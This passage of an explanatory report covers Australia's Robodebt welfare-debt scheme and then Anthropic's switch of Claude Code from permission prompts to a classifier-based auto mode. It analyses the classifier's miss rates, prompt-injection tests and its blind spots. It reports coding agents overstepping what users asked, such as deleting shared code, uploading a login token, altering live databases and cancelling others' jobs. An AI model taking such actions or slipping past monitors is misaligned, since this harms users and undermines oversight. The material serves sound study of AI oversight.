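2. If there was none, the officer contacted the recipient.
3. If the difference remained, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.
4. Only then might the department claim a debt.

Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment.

Under Robodebt, software compared the records and the department wrote to the recipient with instructions to confirm or correct the employer's figure online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the full financial year. It then calculated a debt from the result and could add a 10% penalty.

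The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Officers would have needed 43 years to review them at 20,000 a year. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

### How averaging produced a false debt

Suppose Anna earns A$13,000 in the first half of the financial year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, goes on benefit for 13 fortnights, and correctly reports that she earned nothing in any of them. The software spreads her pay over the whole year:

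A$13,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$500 a fortnight

It now appears that Anna hid A$500 in each fortnight on benefit. Suppose also that recipients may earn A$100 a fortnight freely and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. (The real rules are more complicated.) The software would calculate:

(A$500 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$200 overpaid each fortnight

A$200 × 13 fortnights = A$2,600

With the penalty, the department would demand A$2,860 from someone who owed nothing.

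Ben, by contrast, earns A$500 every fortnight of the year. He also goes on benefit for the second half and reports no income, so he really does owe A$2,600. His annual pay is the same as Anna's, so nobody could tell their cases apart from that figure, however it was divided, but their payslips would show the difference immediately.

Anna could also cause the false debt by honestly confirming online that she had earned A$13,000 that year. The software would then average that amount, with no warning on the screen. Before 2015, officers had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual pay.

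### Who had to prove what

The most important change was to treat the employer's figure as proof of fortnightly income unless the recipient disproved it. This one decision by managers replaced officers' judgements on individual files, and recipients now had to find the evidence that officers used to collect.

Many could not. The department asked about jobs from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. They sent the letters to the addresses on file, which could be years out of date for former recipients.

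Before Robodebt, no debt arose until an officer acted, so the officer was a gate by Baum and Laux's test. Under Robodebt, the recipient became a switch, because the debt went ahead unless she stopped it, and she might not know about it. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. If the same share replied to the 20,000 letters sent each week, the other 12,000 people would be exposed to averaging. According to the department's figures, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts calculated from averages by 27 January 2017.

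### The warnings before the launch

In late 2014, Social Services asked its own lawyers about using averaged income to calculate debts. They replied that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way could be wrong. This check was sound and timely, and the people who made it understood the problem.

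In a February 2015 briefing to ministers, Human Services officials included the proposal and mentioned that it would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging. They wrote that no legislation was needed and that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package, which was one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio.

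Cabinet's review of new policies was the control in this case, and it failed because the ministers reviewing the proposal could not tell what they were approving. The Royal Commission held that Morrison, who did know that the plan involved averaging, should have asked why the legal problem had disappeared. If he had asked Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, she would have told him that Human Services had dropped averaging, according to a passage of the Commission's report quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest compensation. Her answer would have been wrong, but because it would have contradicted what Morrison knew, asking might still have exposed the problem.

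There was strong pressure to go ahead because Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat" and the government wanted budget savings. Officials expected A$1.1 billion from these reviews, before costs. The estimate treated discrepancies as overpayments and did not account for officers having already reviewed the most promising files and probably recovered most of the money. It also depended on keeping staff out of the process.

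Testing could still have caught the fault. Human Services ran pilots and a manual version in 2015, but launched the online system without properly evaluating either. It had planned user testing of the screens for 2017, after the launch. Based on the sampling arithmetic for the refund desk, staff would probably soon have found people like Anna if they had compared a few hundred of the pilot's debts with payslips.

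### Why complaints, the Ombudsman and the tribunal did not stop it

By December 2016, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debts from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the Minister for Human Services explaining why averaging was inaccurate. Compliance officers were struggling with the system too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended "genuine and receptive" consultation with front-line staff and a process for managers to answer their feedback.

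Monitoring therefore worked in the sense that leaders learned of the problem within months. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), but it kept averaging and used the pause to improve how recipients dealt with the system. Ministers attacked the critics in the media. The Royal Commission found that the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about recipients to discourage criticism.

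The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry the same month. Social Services obtained new advice from one of its lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", though the lawyer cited no law for this. It gave the Ombudsman that advice and, when pressed, the 2014 advice as well. Officials explained the contradiction by claiming that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the figures, but the plan had always included this. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. His inquiry had failed as a check, and ministers then quoted his report against everyone who questioned the programme to justify continuing it.

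People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members cancelled debts because an average alone could not prove one. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each of those cases but neither appealed the decisions nor changed the rule, so the decisions helped only the few people who had gone to the tribunal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

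In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department never had it finalised and did not act on it. When a recipient named Masterton took the matter to the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling and so avoid having to correct the system.

But the government's lawyers persuaded the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled a second case, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop claiming debts based on averages alone.

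Knight Capital's controls failed mainly because nobody could tell quickly what the router was doing. With Robodebt, lawyers identified the fault before the launch, and recipients, charities and tribunal members identified it again afterwards. None of them had the authority to change the rule, and the people with that authority kept the rule in place until a court case forced them to stop.

### Debts, refunds and compensation

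The Royal Commission put the debts at A$1.751 billion and the refunds at A$746 million. Beach gives the most recent figures, which are slightly higher.

| | People | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the government unlawfully claimed | About 433,000 | At least A$1.763 billion |
| Part of this that it collected, and later agreed to refund | About 381,000 | About A$751 million |
| First class-action settlement, 2021 | Those who had paid | About A$112 million |
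| Second settlement, approved June 2026 | About 116,000 registered | Up to A$548.5 million |

The second settlement consists of A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the scheme and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the government's total bill for repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of both settlements and all the debts, including those the government cancelled without collecting. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion, more than the A$1.1 billion officials had expected to gain.

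Most people who repaid a false debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who never paid anything can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment and may receive compensation that includes up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, says on its page *New robodebt class action settlement* that fixed payments should run from October 2026 to March 2027 and individual payments should start in mid-2028.

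People had to register by May 2026 to receive anything from the settlement. One objector pointed out that many victims were vulnerable and would probably not realise they had to register, and that the first settlement had not required it. The objection has some force because the original programme also penalised people for not answering a letter.

The Royal Commission linked the programme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt demand had contributed to that death.

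### Who was held responsible

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates serious corruption in the federal government. The two commissions reached different conclusions about most of the six.

| Person and position at the time | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Helped word the Cabinet proposal and did nothing to ensure that Cabinet knew of averaging | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
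| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly acted in a way that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman, or did so | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | The same finding as for Wilson | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
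| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee; halted a request for legal advice to keep the unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

The Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reported in June 2024 that the commission thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. An inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred to the commission, and a retired judge reconsidered the decision. A deputy commissioner questioned all six and 33 other witnesses in private hearings in 2025, and the report followed in March 2026.

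She did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. The commission only has to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities, and it could rely on statements that a criminal court would not admit as evidence. An opinion piece in Independent Australia, *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, argues that the hearings should have been public. Public hearings might have helped people understand how the two inquiries could differ so much, though the deputy commissioner was also concerned about prejudicing any later trial.

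The courts have not decided who was at fault either. As part of the second settlement, the recipients added to their class action a claim that five senior officials had committed misfeasance in public office. This means roughly that the officials knew the programme was unlawful and would harm people, or did not care whether it was unlawful or harmful. The settlement ended that claim without a trial. Beach thought that the case grew stronger from 2017, and that it would have been easy to hold the government liable for its officials' conduct. Taxpayers, including people who received false debts, fund the settlement.

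Investigators looked at the leaders and not at the front-line staff, so this was not the usual moral crumple zone. But the first finding of corrupt conduct came 11 years after Cabinet approved the programme. Responsibility was also easier to deny because one department ran the system and another was responsible for the law.

### Would a person approving each debt have prevented it?

In 2019, The Conversation's *We need human oversight of machine decisions to stop robo-debt drama* argued that Australia needed something like Europe's Article 22, which would have required meaningful human involvement in Robodebt. The case for this is good, because an officer following the old procedure would have looked at Anna's file, asked her about the second half of the year, and obtained her pay records. The officer would then have dropped the false debt before she knew about it. Officers might also have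 spotted the software's other mistakes, such as counting the same earnings twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms.

The alternative explanation is that the rule was unlawful whether a person or a computer applied it. The court declared in *Amato* that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. If the department had told a clerk to average the pay of anyone who did not reply, the clerk could have followed those instructions correctly and still approved Anna's debt unlawfully.

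The programme's history supports this second explanation. Its first version was the PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention program, which the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts as part of Robodebt. Staff handled these cases, yet the department still relied on the annual figures to claim a debt when a recipient did not respond. Later, when the online system performed badly, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, but it continued averaging and the debts were still unlawful.

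Before 2015, officers had a duty to find evidence and the power to demand it from employers, which protected recipients. These checks were expensive. If a proper review took two hours, reviewing 20,000 cases a week would require 40,000 hours, or more than 1,100 officers working 35 hours each. Those officers would also have found that many discrepancies were not debts. Keeping the checks would therefore have reduced the expected savings by adding staff costs and leaving fewer debts to recover. Leaders removed the checks because the budget depended on it, so it is misleading to treat their absence as accidental.

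Officers could have found that particular debts were false and, with enough cases, reported a pattern. Only leaders could stop the programme, refund people who had not complained, take the savings out of the budget or ask Parliament to change the law. A law permitting averaging would have fixed only part of the problem, because averaging would still have assigned Anna income for the time she was on benefit, when she earned nothing.

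### Australia's unfinished law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit these systems. According to Services Australia, in November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, though some only in principle.

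The government has moved faster to change how officials advise ministers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had recommended that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question go to Cabinet with the proposal. If those rules had applied in March 2015, officials would have broken them by leaving out the 2014 advice.

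Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The government finished a public consultation in January 2025, and in July 2026 iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that it had assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework. By 5 November there was no date for a draft, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report by Tin Tức. The House of Representatives was still considering a bill that Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, had introduced in September. It would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and offer a review. These rights are useful, but some Robodebt recipients won their reviews and the department still continued the scheme. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, has proposed compulsory audits, a public register of systems and an independent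 regulator with investigative powers. Those measures come closer to what was missing between 2017 and 2019, provided the regulator can also make departments act on its findings.

Meanwhile, the government has introduced a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. Human assessors collect the information, but since November 2025 they have been unable to override the tool's classification. iTnews reports that some people whose health had worsened were placed at lower levels of support, and that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but as of July the lower house had not passed the bill. The argument for a human override is much stronger here than it was with Robodebt, because the assessor has met the person and may already have evidence that the classification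 is wrong. Even with an override, the tool would make the same mistake for the next applicant unless someone with the authority to change it collected the assessors' corrections.

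## Claude Code's move from permission prompts to automatic checks

Australian officials removed case checks from the welfare system to save money. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic removed a human check from its coding agent, Claude Code, because many of the people responsible for checking seemed not to be doing it. A second AI model now checks the agent's riskier actions instead.

Claude Code writes and changes software on a programmer's computer. If a programmer asks it to repair a failing test, it reads the code, edits a file, and issues a command to run the test. Originally, the user had to approve each file edit and each command by default, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). A *permission prompt* showed the proposed action, and Claude Code waited for an answer. The user was therefore in the loop by Baum and Laux's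 test.

The prompts were meant to prevent mistakes by agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists examples from the company's incident log. Agents had deleted shared versions of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user wanted.

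But a programmer could face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Programmers tired of them could use a *sandbox*, an isolated area where the agent can do little damage, but a sandbox needs more configuration for each new thing the agent has to do. They could also use *bypass mode*, which turns the prompts off.

### How auto mode handles an action

Auto mode is meant to sit between prompts and bypass mode. Each action goes through these steps:

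1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or the organisation has written. A rule can forbid an action, allow it, or require a person's approval. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely. It also lets the agent edit files inside the current project, because programmers can normally undo those edits with version control, the software that records every change.
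3. Most other actions go to the *classifier*, a second model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running unattended, with no one to ask, the program stops.

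The number of blocked actions triggers the last step, escalation, so if the classifier wrongly allows an action, no person hears about it at the time.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and tends to block. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first blocked. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real overeager actions, it also raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%, because it released some that the first stage had correctly blocked.

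With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. This makes it harder for the agent to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also helps against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent. But the classifier often lacks facts it needs. If the agent proposes to cancel a colleague's computing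 job, for example, the job's owner may be recorded only in a file that the classifier doesn't receive.

By default, more than twenty rules tell the classifier what to block. They fall into four groups:

- *Destroying or leaking data*, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data outside the company.
- *Weakening security*, such as turning off the logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
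- *Crossing trust boundaries*, such as running code from unknown sources or searching for passwords.
- *Avoiding review or affecting other people*, such as releasing software to customers or changing jobs that the agent did not start.

The classifier will allow many of these actions if the user has clearly asked for them, but Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. By contrast, a rule that forbids an action outright holds in every mode, including bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

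### From an option to the default

Anthropic launched auto mode on 25 March 2026 as a trial feature for its Team plan, and an administrator had to approve it before staff could use it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through cloud providers, still had to opt in. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most other Claude apps on the same three plans from the following week, and would email enterprise administrators before their default changed.

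*Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026), a blog post of 23 November, reported that auto mode had become the default on every plan. According to Anthropic's documentation in early December, sessions in the terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 unless a setting changes this. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms that this applies to every plan. Administrators now had to act to prevent staff from using auto mode, whereas in March staff could not use it until an administrator allowed it.

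Administrators now also make several decisions that users used to make one prompt at a time. They choose which mode sessions start in, whether auto mode is available at all, and where the agent may send code and files. By default, the classifier trusts only the current project and the online copies linked to it. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier blocks the agent from sending code to the rest of a company's code store or files to a team's storage until someone adds those places to a list of trusted infrastructure. Administrators can also add actions that the classifier must never approve, and require a person's approval for chosen steps, such as sending finished code to the shared version.

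The new settings reach each user's computer when Claude Code next starts, or at an hourly check. The most important one, which disables auto mode, at first had no effect on sessions already running in that mode. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that version 2.1.251 fixed this. Before the fix, an agent working overnight could have carried on in auto mode until the session ended.

Anthropic writes the part of the classifier's instructions that administrators cannot change, which covers how to interpret an action and what counts as the user's consent. Anthropic can also change the classifier between versions, so an organisation that tested auto mode in April cannot assume that the results still hold in December.

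### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's case for the change begins with usage data showing that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Anthropic concludes that many people click through prompts reflexively.

A low override rate doesn't show whether programmers are reviewing actions carefully, just as it didn't at the refund desk. If 30 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous or unwanted, a careful programmer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, but so does a careless one who refuses 30 at random and stops, on average, only about one of the bad actions.

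The comparison with plans is more informative but also imperfect. Users can reject a plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, so many of the rejected plans were probably not dangerous. Plans are also easier to judge than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval, finds that most prompts in real products show only the raw command on one line. The 39% figure shows that users will push back when they understand what they are approving, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

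Even careful reading may not be enough, because the text of a command often does not reveal its effects, for example when it starts a script the user has not seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information, with some reports in both groups. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere, such as in what the agent did an hour earlier.

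Users took steps to avoid the prompts, which is better evidence of inattention. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect, though it is not clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Those sessions would otherwise have no check, so even a mediocre classifier would be an improvement.

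In March, Anthropic had recommended auto mode mainly to these users. It warned that the mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who read every prompt. Making auto mode the default for everyone required evidence about how carefully people read permission prompts.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

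Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing reviewers by planting a known error and seeing whether they catch it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but they didn't know the study was about permission prompts.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

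The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only auto mode blocked and how many only the testers refused. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
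| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a company used both checks, so that a command ran only if auto mode and the programmer both allowed it. Together they would have stopped:

137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands

943 ÷ 1,053 = 89.6%

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%. Adding the programmer increases the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points, but the programmer then has to answer every prompt.

The testers also did worse on the commands that most needed a second check, which were the 116 that auto mode had wrongly allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 13.6% of these, or 16, but they refused six. These commands were apparently harder for people to catch too.

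### How much of this is fatigue?

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline is much better evidence of approval fatigue than one Citigroup trader dismissing warnings, because it comes from many people facing the same kind of task.

Part of the fall could have occurred because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were less careful than the others from the start, since people who click without reading get through prompts faster. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

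Fatigue explains only a small part of the result. If all the testers had stayed at their early refusal rate of 17%, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have gone through. Shorter sessions or regular breaks would therefore not have made these testers good reviewers. They might have done better with prompts that explained what a command would do, but the experiment did not test this.

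Fatigue affects how many actions an organisation should send to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a coding agent whose reviewer becomes less careful with each request. In the model, sending every action to the reviewer is less safe than sending only some, because routine requests use up the attention needed for dangerous ones. The result is calculated rather than observed in real reviewers, but the fall from 17% to 5% is the kind of decline the model assumes. The result supports having an administrator reserve human approval for a few chosen steps.

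### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, designed and published the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects. A tester loses nothing if a command deletes a database in someone else's test environment, whereas a programmer with three weeks of work in a database has a strong reason to read the prompt and is more likely to recognise the database's name. However, being paid and evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual.

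The commands were "clearly dangerous", which favors a classifier that detects the usual forms of danger. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor used. If it used only a few, the 89% mostly measures performance on those few. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands either side refused in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

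Even so, programmers at work would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode. The artificial setting seems unlikely to explain that whole gap, at least for obvious dangers and for people who face a steady stream of prompts. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about someone who gets three prompts a day, each with a clear explanation.

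*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's comment on the announcement, reaches a similar view. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation, especially on prompt injection.

### Real sessions and planted attacks

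Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, on a scale from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Level 7 includes deleting records from a live database. Harmful actions at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

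These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they could mislead if the safety systems flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the systems flag 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Manual mode would then have 63 harmful sessions (6.3% of 1,000) and auto mode would have 72 (2.4% of 3,000), despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not give the totals needed to check this.

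Users also chose their own modes at that time. Anthropic advised them to review changes to important live systems by hand, so manual sessions may have included more work where a mistake could do serious damage. The comparison is useful because it comes from real projects, unlike the testers' experiment, but I would not treat the difference between 6.3% and 2.4% as the effect of auto mode.

At Anthropic's request, two outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both the attacks Apollo had shown Anthropic and others it had withheld. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto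 mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because the classifier had very little to stop. Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even in bypass mode, where only 0.09% succeeded on average.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. With the GPT-5.6 Sol model, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded in that mode, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. These figures come from a competitor's announcement, which acknowledges that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before.

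### Why another study found an 81% miss rate

Auto mode did much worse in the main independent test. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it for *Measuring the Permission Gate* on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests whose wording left room for the agent to do too much. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. The other tasks involved deleting old versions of code, removing stored files and restarting services. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch.

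Across the 128 requests, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected an off-limits item, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81.0%.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 |
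| All | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 |

Over a third of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. Skipping the check is reasonable for ordinary code, which a programmer can restore, but riskier when project files, such as a list of running services, control something outside the project. The agent in these tests used the tools it had and was not trying to avoid the check. An organisation with such projects could require a person to approve changes to those files.

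Even among the actions that reached it, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones. The difference from the 11% in Anthropic's experiment comes mainly from the type of danger. Anyone who knows what a database-wiping command does can see that it is dangerous, but a command that cancels the wrong person's job looks the same as one that cancels the right person's. To tell them apart, the classifier would have to know who owns the job, and Anthropic deliberately withholds most of the information that could show this. Ji and colleagues say their figure is not comparable with the 17% that Anthropic reported in March, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

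Auto mode's miss rate in an organisation will depend on the mix of work there. If 90% of a company's dangerous actions are obvious and auto mode misses 11% of them, while the other 10% involve mistaken targets and it misses 70% of those, the overall miss rate is about 17%. If the two types are equally common, it is about 41%. A manager cannot learn from published figures which mix applies, so a company would have to try auto mode on its own tasks, with harmless copies of its systems.

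AmPermBench is also limited because it used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and artificial tasks. Removal of stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and the miss rate is about 64% when that category is excluded. Another model judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including whether code is going to a public or a private place and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The results may therefore be out of date, though none of those additions would obviously reveal who owns a computing job.

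AmPermBench also had no human reviewers, so it shows that auto mode is weak on mistaken targets, but not that permission prompts would be better. A programmer who saw a prompt to cancel job 4819 might remember that hers was 4812, or might click "approve" as the testers did. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no check. Auto mode stopped some unsafe actions but also interfered with legitimate ones, particularly when the request involved live systems.

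A more promising remedy may be to give the human or model reviewer better information. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed a command that the user had explicitly requested. One command also destroyed source code, and the other destroyed part of a database. In the paper's alternative, the approving model receives a short report of what the command changes when it runs in a sandbox. With that report, the model blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. A person reading the prompt would have needed the same information, since the user had asked for both commands.

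### Where programmers still approve by hand

In its August announcement, Anthropic continued to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, describes some experienced users who already divide their work this way. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineer Kai Zhou runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode and checks on them when necessary. When the agent comments on a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to reading each comment before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous deletion commands in their settings, so stopping those commands doesn't depend on the classifier.

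Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its engineering platform manager set his own auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. At Gusto, a company that serves small businesses, the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. That figure does not measure how often the classifier was right.

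Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns off auto mode when he works directly on live infrastructure and checks each command himself. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, and says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is easy to accept in manual mode, because he has read the command and could have refused it. But he may be asleep when the agent acts in auto mode, under trust settings an administrator chose and a classifier Anthropic wrote. Companies that hold the programmer responsible in both cases risk creating a moral crumple zone, unless he has a real chance to inspect the agent's work before it affects anyone else. For much of this work, that chance comes when the agent hands over its finished code.

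## Human review of code written by agents

The handover is usually a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the shared version of a program. A colleague reads the changes, comments on them, and approves or rejects them. After approval, the author *merges* them into the shared version, and from there they can reach customers. In a company that no longer approves each command an agent runs, this review is often a person's last chance to reject the work.

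A pull request is in some ways a better point for human review than a permission prompt. The reviewer sees the whole change at once and can judge its purpose, and one pull request may replace fifty prompts. But the pull request contains only the code, so if the agent deleted a database while writing it, the reviewer will find out too late or not at all.

### A company that asked for twice as many changes

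In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened through the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper does not name, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

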